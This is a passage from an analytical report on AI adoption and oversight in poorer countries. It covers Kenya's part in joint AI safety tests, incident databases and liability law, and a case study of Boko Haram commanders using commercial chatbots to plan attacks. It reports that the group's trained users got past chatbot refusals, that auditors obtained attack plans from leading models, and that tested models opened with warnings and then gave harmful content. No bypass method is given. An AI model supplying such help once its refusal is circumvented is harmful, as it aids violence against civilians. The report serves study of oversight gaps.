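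The best evidence that a cheap product can change how quickly a country adopts AI comes from China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a free chatbot in January 2025, and China's AI User Share then rose from 8% to 20% within months, while the American share stayed at around 25%. Misra and colleagues estimate that China has more than 195 million users. China is a somewhat special case because the leading American chatbots are not officially available there, and Microsoft's Chinese data are incomplete. But DeepSeek use is also two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere, according to a report on Microsoft's data by The Decoder, a technology news site.

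The African figure shows that a free product from a new supplier spreads quickly. It doesn't show how many Africans run downloaded models, even though DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Somebody in Accra who opens the DeepSeek app is using a hosted model, and the company can see the conversation. Microsoft's data misses people who run a model on their own machine or through a local start-up's app, because they never visit any of the 19 services.

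Running a downloaded model takes skill and hardware. The largest ones need specialised servers, and the versions that fit on a laptop are much weaker. So open-weight models will probably reach most people in poor countries indirectly, through a bank's customer service or a farming app whose developer rented a server, and users may never learn which model answered.

### Language, electricity and the price of a phone

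Language models learn from text, and nearly half of the text on the web is in English. Models work badly in the many languages that have almost no text online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much this reduces AI use. In 2025, AI User Share was 9.9% in countries where the dominant language has little online text, such as Afghanistan, Cambodia and Ethiopia, and 21.3% in the others.

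Most of that difference is due to poverty. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age leaves a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The often-quoted 20% comes from this smaller gap, because about 12% of people in these countries would have used AI with a better-served language, instead of 10%. The uncertainty around the 20% is wide, from 4% to 38%, because few well-served countries are similar enough to the poorly served ones to compare.

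The labels are also rough. Benin counts as a country with a well-served language and Côte d'Ivoire does not, although French is the official language of both. Because Microsoft pools its West African data, Benin and Burkina Faso have identical AI shares but opposite labels, so the model treats them as evidence that language makes no difference there. That would tend to hide an effect, so 20% may well be too low. The researchers' checks with other ways of sorting countries gave similar or larger gaps.

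Models are getting better at languages other than English. On a general knowledge test in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. By August 2024 GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese, higher than GPT-3.5 had scored in English. Microsoft credits such gains for much of the recent growth in the share of people using AI in Asia. South Korea's share rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

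That account is plausible, but newer models also improved at everything else, and Japanese and Korean have far more text online than Chichewa or Dari. The study of poorly served languages found no sign that their gap was closing or growing between 2024 and 2025, though one year is a short time to see a change.

Electricity is less of an obstacle than it was for earlier technologies, since 88.9% of people in the South now have some access to it, though access doesn't guarantee a steady supply. Phones and skills matter more. According to Talk Africa, the official responsible for broadcasting in Kenya said 60% of people within range of a network were still offline because they lacked digital skills or couldn't afford a device. By Microsoft's count, only 48.2% of people in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in the North. Building masts has already brought most of the gains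 it can, and the remaining barriers fall more slowly.

### Chatbots and agents

AI User Share does not distinguish between the use of chatbots and the use of AI agents. A chatbot answers a question, and the user decides what to do with the answer. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running a program, filling in a form or sending messages from the user's account.

Data on AI agents are sparse, and the best cover programmers. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub, counted the changes to shared code that developers made with AI agents. The number rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft gives no breakdown by country. The global share of people using AI rose by less than a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so delegated work in this one occupation grew much faster than the number of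 AI users worldwide.

Agents will probably reach poor countries later than chatbots did, but not by many years. An hour of an agent's work uses far more computing than a short answer, so companies have more reason to charge for it, and twenty dollars a month is a large sum in Zambia. Free plans generally offer a weaker model, or a few questions a day to a strong one. But in late 2026 the best downloadable models were only some months behind the best closed ones, and anyone who can rent a server can build an agent on them. A delay of some months is short compared with the seven years Kenya took to make its mobile money liability rules binding.

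### Whether AI will leapfrog as phones did

Mobile phones let African countries skip the landline, but sceptics can argue that AI offers no similar shortcut. Using a chatbot requires electricity, a network, a device and the ability to read, and Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy. AI use follows income closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across countries.

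The pace of growth supports the sceptics more than the early headlines about ChatGPT did. The number of phone lines per 100 Nigerians nearly doubled in 2005. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI in the Global South rose from 13.1% to 16.2% in a little over a year, and that Kenya's share rose by less than one percentage point in about the same time. The comparison is imperfect because it sets phone lines in one country against AI users in many, and Microsoft's figures may miss growth inside WhatsApp. Still, after a very fast start, AI use seems to be growing more slowly than phone use did from a similar level.

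The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists much the same constraints on adoption as the sceptics do, but is more hopeful about what countries can do despite them. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do one task and work in local languages, over attempts to build frontier models. A farmer might use one to ask about a crop disease by voice message, or a nurse might use one to check a dose. On this view, small AI lets a country leapfrog its shortage of agronomists and doctors, much as M-Pesa made up for a shortage of bank branches.

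The two camps disagree mostly about whether AI will make poor countries richer, and much less about how many people will use it. Facebook reached 30% of Myanmar's population without anyone showing that it raised incomes, and a chatbot that helps with homework and love letters could spread the same way. A finding that AI does little for productivity in Kenya would therefore be poor evidence that few Kenyans will use it.

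If the sceptics are right, the limit on chatbot use in the South is well below the 65.7% of people who are online, perhaps below the 48.2% with basic digital skills, and it rises only as fast as schools and incomes improve. Use could still double from its present level. If the World Bank is right, voice services and tools built into clinics and farming programmes would bring in people who can't read or don't own a smartphone, and the limit would be higher than the internet figures suggest. Much of that extra use would run through local firms, often on open-weight models, so Microsoft's count of visits to AI sites wouldn't include it.

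## Which countries can test AI systems, record harms and award compensation

Microsoft estimates that about one in six working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in mid-2026. At that time, Kenya was the only low- or middle-income country in the main international network of government institutes that test AI. It also had an AI bill before parliament, and its data protection law already let people claim compensation. Kenya is probably the African country closest to being able to test AI systems, record harms and award compensation, but it still depends on foreign institutes and companies for much of this work.

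### The network of testing institutes

The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya joined at the start, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo (Mabonga, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

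Some countries outside the network can also test AI. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and India announced its own institute in January 2025.

Members can attend meetings, use shared guidance and take part in joint tests. In 2026 they completed their first guide to good practice, written for outside evaluators. The French member also published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power and staff. The advice is to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether a deeper one is worth the money. This is useful to a small institute, but the institute still needs people to run the tests.

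Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the reports of the network's three published joint tests and recorded what each member did:

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led, ran models | led, ran models | led, ran models |
| UK | led, ran models | led, ran models | led, ran models |
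| US | led, ran models | commented on results | took no part |
| Japan | no recorded role | helped lead, ran models | translated, checked answers |
| Australia | no recorded role | ran models | ran models |
| France | no recorded role | supplied a test, checked answers | wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | no recorded role | translated, checked answers | ran models |
| European Union | no recorded role | commented on results | ran models |
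| Canada | no recorded role | translated, checked answers | translated, checked answers |
| Kenya | no recorded role | checked answers | wrote tasks, translated, checked answers |

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model themselves. Canada is rich, so poverty can't be the whole explanation, and both may have agreed to specialise in other work. Adan and colleagues also warn that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so an institute with no recorded role may still have contributed.

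### What Kenya did in the joint tests

In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the prompts on its own testing platform, and a third model marked each answer as acceptable or not. Reviewers at each institute then checked the marks in the languages they knew. Kenya's institute checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the report.

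The automated marker disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Most often, the marker had passed an answer in which the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. A country with nobody to read answers in its own languages would miss these failures.

In the joint exercise, safeguards generally held up slightly less well outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap in one small open-weight model. The joint exercise ran its tests only once in most languages and had few reviewers. The two models it tested are also much weaker than what Kenyans can use now, so it is better evidence about how to test than about how safe current chatbots are.

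The July 2025 exercise covered AI agents. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the Kenyan institute notes that people use Kiswahili for health care, education and banking, where an agent's mistake could do real damage. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need. Apart from the leading pair, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its platform and supplied the scoring guide.

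The automated markers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the marking. In most risk categories, they disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had put local risks into the test, but the automated marking was among the least reliable in Kiswahili, Kenya's national language. By October 2026 the network had not published a later joint test.

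Adan and colleagues call an evaluator independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and carry on afterwards without anyone else's approval. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no public record shows that it has its own computers for testing. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, found that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and Wiaterek worked on both papers, so the papers probably define an institute differently.

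Computing power is not the main obstacle for modest tests. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors for its speech recognition study, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. A Spanish team tested a model for reading ultrasound scans from five African countries on one ordinary graphics card.

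All twelve projects depended on money or access that would run out. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term grants and credits. None of the projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to affect the decision to release it. Only Sunbird and a South African project on the sentiment of tweets rated "high" for independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this rating partly follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence.

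Kenya is now working with countries including Australia and the UK on a declaration about AI safety, with particular attention to children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The declaration may bring in partners, but it won't show whether an agent can safely handle a Kenyan bank's customer accounts in Kiswahili.

### Who could make a company pay

In June 2026 Kenya and Ethiopia had draft AI laws, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were considering legislation, according to *AI Regulation in Africa* (allAfrica, 2026) by the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner and an advisory committee. Kenya's payments rules began to apply to M-Pesa just over three years after the president signed the payments law, so a bill still before parliament in 2026 may not help anyone for several years.

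Two middle-income countries outside Africa, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, have gone further by passing AI laws in late 2025. Both laws took effect in early 2026, so the courts have had less than a year to apply them.

Until a country has an AI law, victims have to rely on older laws. In Kenya, one of these is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which entitles people to compensation when a breach of its rules harms them. If a lender's chatbot leaked a customer's debts to her employer, she would have a claim.

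Many other harms from AI involve no misuse of personal data. A parent who gives a child the wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice would have to sue under consumer or negligence law and show that the developer owed users a duty of care and that the advice caused the injury. Someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money has a clear claim against the fraudster, if the fraudster can be found. Segun and colleagues count 39 African countries with cybercrime or cybersecurity laws, but catching a fraudster doesn't make the developer of the voice model liable.

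Jurisdiction is another obstacle, as it was for the Ethiopians suing Meta, because a chatbot company may have no staff or contractors in any African country.

Yilma and Mutung'u think African countries need AI laws, but they question adding new ones while governments mostly don't enforce earlier technology laws. Many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up a regulator, or have set one up without enough money to enforce the law. Kenya's and Ethiopia's AI bills borrow the European Union's approach, which bans AI uses that pose unacceptable risks and sets requirements for less risky ones. Yilma and Mutung'u argue that such rules assume well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights.

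If Kenya copied Europe's rules, a foreign developer that already meets them could comply in Kenya at little extra cost, so a small regulator would have fewer disputes with it. But this helps only with companies that want to comply. Collecting damages from companies that don't takes a regulator or court with the money to pursue them.

### How harms get into the databases

Two international databases collect AI incidents without depending on governments to report them. The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find news articles that describe harm or a risk of harm from AI and to group articles about the same event. Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database, where editors review it and attach it to a new or existing incident.

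Both methods start from public information, so if a farmer loses a crop after following a chatbot's advice and tells only his neighbours, neither database will include the case.

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that African cases averaged about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. About 18% of the world's people live in Africa. Most of the African cases involved deepfakes, scams and fraud.

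Iradukunda faults the continent's limited monitoring rather than the databases. Deepfakes of politicians are made to be seen, and fact-checkers look for them. But someone has to notice that a clinic's software repeatedly misjudges patients, and have a reason to tell a journalist, before the press can report it.

The gap between the two percentages suggests that the African share also depends on how each database finds incidents. The AI Incident Database's editors search African news sites and fact-checking services, and its share of African incidents is about three times the OECD monitor's. Iradukunda's analysis appeared on that database's blog, so its account of the database's efforts isn't independent. Part of the shortfall may also reflect fewer actual incidents, because a smaller share of people use AI in Africa than elsewhere.

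Some national bodies already count related harms. Several African countries have computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and could also take reports about AI. Their existing figures show that this would need a lot of work. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, according to Segun and colleagues. That is roughly 15 for every Kenyan, so most must be automatic detections of suspicious traffic, and the total is a very poor guide to how many people lost money.

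Kenya is also taking on one narrow part of the work an incident office would do. Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya joins Spain, EU and France in push to protect children* reports that the country will be a regional centre for the rapid removal of AI-generated child abuse material. The centre will have a defined harm to look for and an action to take on each report, and no general AI incident system in Africa seems to have both.

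### What the governance audits counted

The most quoted figure on African oversight comes from Segun and colleagues, who report that 26.8% of the African countries measured (11 of 41) showed concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The data are from the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which surveyed 138 countries. A country counted as active if researchers found evidence of at least one of government frameworks, government actions or work by groups outside government.

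That test is generous because a country could pass if a university or charity was active, even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and part of it was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy. If none of the 13 unmeasured countries had done anything either, the share for the whole continent would be 20%.

The figure is also old. The researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, and chatbots had not spread far for most of that period. It leaves out Kenya's entry into the testing network and South Africa's draft AI policy, both from 2024. It overstates how many African states had working safety institutions in 2023, but more states are doing something about AI safety now than it counts.

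The Africa AI Governance Index 2026 is more recent and covers all 54 states. According to Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap*, 97 fellows working in their home countries scored each state on 80 indicators in eight weighted groups. About 15 states had adopted a national AI framework and 24 more were drafting one. Every region scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. Dedicated budgets, independent oversight authorities and ways of measuring results were "exceptionally rare".

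Local researchers can find documents and officials that a foreign team would miss, but they may judge their own governments more kindly or more harshly than outsiders would. That could distort a ranking of countries, though it is less likely to explain why all the regions show the same gap between plans and delivery.

Lawyers Hub concludes that most African countries can't control computing, data and rules on their own, and that groups of neighbouring countries should try to do so together. West Africa already has a binding regional framework on data. Segun and colleagues want a single African AI safety institute to test locally developed models and study risks across the continent. Regional cooperation makes most sense for testing, because several countries can use the same Kiswahili or Hausa test, and less sense for compensation, because a victim needs a court that can order someone to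 pay.

### How fast such institutions have spread

How quickly African governments joined the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme and passed data protection laws gives a rough idea of how quickly they might start recording AI harms and assigning liability. Countries in the programme collect reports of suspected side effects and send them to a shared database, much as an AI incident office might. Data protection laws are the nearest precedent for AI liability, because they create rights against companies, often foreign ones, and usually require a new regulator.

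Ampadu and colleagues, in a 2016 study in the journal *Drug Safety*, counted two African members of the WHO programme in 1992 and 35 in September 2015. Cape Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001, and Segun and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 36 countries with one. National AI strategies, which began with Mauritius in 2018, are a useful comparison:

| Institution | First African countries | Latest count | Average number added per year |
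|---|---|---|---|
| WHO drug-monitoring programme | 2 in 1992 | 35 in 2015 | 1.4 |
| Data protection law | 1 in 2001 | 36 in 2024 | 1.5 |
| National AI strategy or framework | 1 in 2018 | about 15 in 2026 | 1.8 |

Drug monitoring and data protection each took 23 years to reach about two thirds of the continent's countries. At a steady pace, each would have reached half of them after about 17 years. Institutions, like technologies, often spread slowly at first, so reaching half probably took a little longer. These figures are averages between two dates, so they don't show whether the pace changed.

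AI strategies have spread slightly faster, but a strategy is the easiest of the three to produce. A testing institute needs specialists, and Lawyers Hub estimates that only 3% of the world's AI talent lives in Africa. However, the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and countries that legislate later can copy earlier laws. AI laws will probably spread at about the pace of data protection laws, or somewhat faster, and testing institutes more slowly.

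The counts also measure only whether countries have joined or passed laws, not whether they do the work involved. Ampadu and colleagues found that, 23 years after the first African countries joined, the continent had supplied 0.88% of the reports in the WHO database, though it had about 16% of the world's people. Africans take fewer prescription drugs than Europeans or Americans, which explains some of the difference. But most African countries were members by then, so membership alone didn't produce a steady flow of reports.

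African cases make up a larger share of both AI databases than of the WHO's, though no African government has a comparable duty to report to them. Journalists and fact-checkers seem to have recorded AI harms better than national reporting centres recorded harms from medicines. They can't cover everything, but they don't have to wait for a ministry to set up an office.

### Whether developers' monitoring can fill the gap

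Developers of hosted models already watch for misuse in every country where people use them, and some publish reports on what they find. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation in Ghana, which had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election. OpenAI did not need a Ghanaian AI law or testing institute to find and ban the accounts.

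In some ways a developer is better placed to catch misuse than a national office would be. An office in Accra may never hear about a scam if no victim complains. The developer can see the scammer drafting the messages and close the account the same day. It can also connect cases in several countries that no single government would link. If most AI use in poor countries stays on hosted models, this monitoring will probably prevent more harm in the next few years than new national offices will.

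Developers' monitoring misses open-weight models that people run themselves. When a local firm builds a farming or banking app on a hosted model, the developer sees the app's requests but may not know who is behind them. Monitoring also fails when users get past the safeguards unnoticed. Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, bypassed the safeguards of several commercial chatbots. Detection is likely to be weaker in languages that the safeguards handle badly.

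Many harms involve no misuse. If a parent asks about a child's fever and gets a wrong answer, the conversation may not look suspicious, and the developer doesn't learn what happened to the child. A hospital or police station may learn of the harm but usually doesn't see the conversation. An incident office could connect the two, but only if companies had to share what they knew.

Companies also decide which cases to publish. When a company reports a few bans in Ghana, readers cannot tell how many other accounts it examined there or how many it missed. Bans also do not compensate anyone, and the Ghanaian voters who read the group's comments got no correction and no way to complain.

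Kenya has begun to deal with one developer directly. In September 2026 its government signed a joint declaration on responsible AI, research and applications with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Kenya's central bank once used a similar relationship with Safaricom to get monthly figures on M-Pesa before the country had any payments law. Kenya could ask AI developers for similar reports on the number of users in the country, the accounts they have closed and the kinds of harm they have found.

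Kenya is in a weaker position this time. Unlike Safaricom, an American AI company could lose the whole Kenyan market with little effect on its business, so it would supply those figures mainly by choice.

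## Boko Haram's use of commercial chatbots, and how it came to light

Former members of Boko Haram say that foreign jihadists began visiting its camps in about 2023 to teach commanders how to use commercial chatbots. The public learned of this on 10 July 2026, when Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*. In the meantime, the developers could monitor the chatbots, but Nigeria seems to have had no office collecting reports of harm from AI.

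Boko Haram has two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) is aligned with Islamic State, and the other is known by the initials of its Arabic name, JAS. The insurgency has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

### What the former members described

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of both factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. ADF, a security magazine, reports that they were last involved in 2024. Although Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, she needed a lot of time to win people's trust, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts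 of terror* (2026).

The former members said commanders used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, get help with weapons and explosives, keep operations secret, and later review what had gone wrong. Both factions had set up AI units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International. The units put commanders' questions to the chatbots and passed the answers back. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves.

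Contacts outside Nigeria helped with laptops, accounts and paid subscriptions. The chatbots refused some requests, but former members said trained users could often get an answer anyway. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the uses of AI they described were all conventional.

Specialists had believed that the groups' use of AI was far more limited. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described the use of AI by African terrorist groups as "emerging, with little sophistication", and gave ISWAP's editing of videos and messages as an example. If the former members are right, ISWAP had by then been training commanders for about eighteen months or more. Specialists relied mostly on what extremists posted online, which is useful but can't show what happens in a camp. Even in 2026, two researchers whose work appears in DW's *Could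 AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* were watching supporters discuss AI in messaging channels.

### From first use to first record

The former members gave approximate dates. One commander said he first saw OpenAI's logo at a training session in "2023 or 2024", Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*. Most of the use they described took place before the end of 2024, and only one could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

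Press accounts also disagree about the interviews. France 24 puts the most recent one in mid-2025, but Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. Her own dates give this timeline:

| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First training to first interviews | 2023 to summer 2025 | 1½ to 2½ years |
| First interviews to publication | Summer 2025 to 10 July 2026 | about 1 year |
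| Publication to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor | 10 to 11 July 2026 | 1 day |

The total delay was two and a half to three and a half years. It was shorter for later uses. For example, a question a commander asked in December 2024 took about 19 months to become public.

The OECD monitor took only a day, so better software there would have saved almost no time. Most of the delay came before anyone had asked a former member about AI and published the answer. The study took the remaining year, including a second round of interviews. Juelich wants governments, companies and researchers to share evidence sooner. She briefed Anthropic and Google before publication.

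Ndagi's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* also brought the study to readers of the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, by way of The New York Times.

The monitor's entry, OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), is a poor record of what happened. According to its AI-generated summary, the chatbots "directly improved" the group's capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the one in the study. The entry is also dated July 2026, so anyone who uses the monitor to count harms by year will place this one about three years too late.

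Microsoft estimates that 8.7% of working-age Nigerians used generative AI in 2025, though the estimate pools Nigeria with its neighbours. Boko Haram's commanders were therefore probably using chatbots before a tenth of the country did. Measuring the oversight gap only from when a technology comes into wide use will miss harms like this one, because a small group with money and foreign teachers can adopt the technology earlier.

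### Who could have seen it sooner

The chatbots' developers were best placed to see this use because they held the conversations, account details and payment records. Former members described refused requests and blocked accounts, so the companies' systems had apparently reacted to some of it.

It would have been much harder to tell that the user was a Boko Haram commander. People outside Nigeria had helped set up the accounts, and many of the questions, such as how to repair a vehicle, would have looked ordinary. The group also spread its questions over at least six companies' products, so each company saw only some of them.

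The companies may also have been looking for other kinds of threats. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies' safety hiring, risk reports and grants focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and give relatively little attention to conventional attacks. That fits this case, in which the group asked about ordinary weapons and tactics.

Nigeria's security services could question many defectors, but most would have known little about chatbots, because the factions kept them from ordinary fighters. More than 50,000 people have reportedly surrendered to the authorities, according to the Pulitzer Center. RESOLVE Network (2022) describes Operation Safe Corridor, a state programme that since 2016 has taken in defectors whom military intelligence judges to be low-risk. The commanders who knew about the chatbots were probably less likely to be judged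 low-risk. The published accounts don't connect Juelich's interviewees with the programme.

The security services may have known about Boko Haram's chatbot use and kept it secret. Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, says that companies may notice suspicious users, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, and researchers may learn relevant facts from interviews, but nobody has a safe way to combine this information. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she proposes a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives would share what they know. Such a centre could have informed its members sooner, but it would do less for the public record, and Nigerian officials might not be included.

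Incident databases had no chance of seeing it sooner, because they collect what someone has already published.

### What the developers replied

Google disputed the findings. Its spokesman told The New York Times, for *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, that its technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". It isn't clear from this whether the experts examined real conversations with Gemini or only the descriptions in Juelich's paper. If they found the conversations, Google could date the use far more precisely than interviews can, but if they read only the paper, they were judging answers that former fighters remembered from a year or more before.

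OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it bans terrorist activity, designs its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence, and can disable accounts and work with the police. Anthropic said it has automated safeguards and teams that look for dangerous activity, and that "no single company can counter these threats alone". In the Examiner's account, neither company said whether it had noticed Boko Haram's accounts before Juelich did, which would have been useful for the public to know.

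The companies also said their safeguards had improved since 2024. That may well be true, but the study doesn't test it, and newer tests are not very reassuring. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, gave more than two dozen leading models thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The models fully refused 57% of them, though some of the other answers may have been partial or harmless. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. These tests show that the safeguards can still fail, but they don't show whether Boko Haram is still getting past them.

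### How far to trust the accounts

The interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier, and they had reasons to distort their accounts. A man who hopes for leniency may attribute his own work to the foreign trainers or the chatbot. Someone who served in an AI unit may exaggerate its importance, and others may leave out whatever would incriminate them.

The interview accounts can be partly checked. The two factions are rivals, yet former members of both described foreign training, dedicated units and tight control over access. Twenty-seven people gave 57 interviews, so Juelich could compare a person's answers over time. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Hersman said much the same about her research, though she also called such interviews imperfect on their own. The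 companies hold the conversation logs, which would be far better evidence.

Both factions therefore very likely used commercial chatbots for military purposes and organised training in how to do so. The dates, the number of users and the quality of the answers are much less certain.

How much chatbots helped Boko Haram is the least certain part of this account. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. The study doesn't measure how much of this came from AI, or claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. Some of the improvement may have come from the foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots, since they belonged to networks that have long passed on weapons skills and tactics.

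To separate the two, a researcher would need to know which commanders received training and when, then compare their attacks before and after. The study of phone masts in Iraq could make a similar comparison because the phone company had recorded when each mast went live. The training session is dated only to "2023 or 2024", which is too vague for this method.

Other specialists expect modest effects. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published the same day as Juelich's report, points out that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and that groups often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. But a chatbot can help a group get better at simple methods, which is mostly what the former members described. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point similarly says that generative AI lets extremists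 research targets and attack methods far more thoroughly than search engines did. It treats the invention of new attack methods as a theoretical possibility.

### What one case can show about use elsewhere

The case is good evidence that an empty incident database doesn't mean nobody is misusing AI. Misuse was easier to detect in northeast Nigeria than in most places, because the group used hosted models and thousands of people had left the insurgency and could talk. Even so, it took at least two and a half years to come to light. The delay could easily be longer with an open-weight model, which leaves the company no logs.

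Juelich's report is weaker evidence that other groups are doing the same. She argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its network. That is a reasonable guess, but her interviews covered only Boko Haram. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises separate research that found a marked rise during 2025 in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. Investigators may also have become more likely to check a suspect's chatbot history, which would raise the number of documented plots even if use stayed the same.

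The case also provides little evidence about everyday harms, such as wrong medical advice. Juelich had spent years studying one of the deadliest armed groups in the world, and few clinics receive that kind of attention.

One delay is also a very poor basis for estimating the usual delay. If every hidden use of this kind had the same fixed chance of coming to light each year, a single case that took three years would give a 95% confidence interval for the average delay of about ten months to more than a century. The cases that have surfaced are likely to be the quicker ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by December 2026 nobody could have observed a delay of much more than four years, even if longer delays are common.

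## What the cases share, and a worked forecast for AI

In Nigeria, Kenya and Myanmar, a quarter of the people were using a new technology at least six years before anyone could make its supplier pay for a harm. The table compares these three cases and adds chatbots in the Global South. It defines wide use as 25%, between the 10% and 30% thresholds used for the earlier dates, and interpolates between known counts. The measure of use differs by country: phone lines per 100 people in Nigeria, M-Pesa customers per adult in Kenya, and Facebook accounts per person of any age in Myanmar.

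| Technology | Arrived | Passed 25% | Evaluation | Incident reporting | Liability | Years from 25% to liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, Nigeria | 2001 | early 2007 | no known test | no dated system; SIM register purged in 2024 | 2015, a fine paid to the state | 8 |
| M-Pesa, Kenya | 2007 | start of 2009 | February 2007 | February 2015 | February 2015 | 6 |
| Facebook, Myanmar | by 2011 | late 2016 | November 2018 | none inside the country | none by late 2026 | 10 and growing |
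| Chatbots, Global South | November 2022 | not yet, on average | a few countries, from 2023 | no general system in Africa | older laws in most countries | unknown |

### What the three cases have in common

Private companies brought in all three technologies, usually with foreign money, and governments did little more than license them or decline to object. Customers could join for little money through prepaid airtime, free M-Pesa deposits, or a cheap SIM card with free access to Facebook. M-Pesa passed 25% use two years after it arrived, while phones and Facebook took five or six years.

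The rules clearly followed a scandal only in Myanmar, where Facebook banned the army chief within hours of a UN report. In Kenya the rival banks complained, and the central bank had drafted its payments bill before M-Pesa took its final form. Nigeria fined MTN for missing a deadline. In each case somebody with influence had to press for action, and the people harmed usually had no influence.

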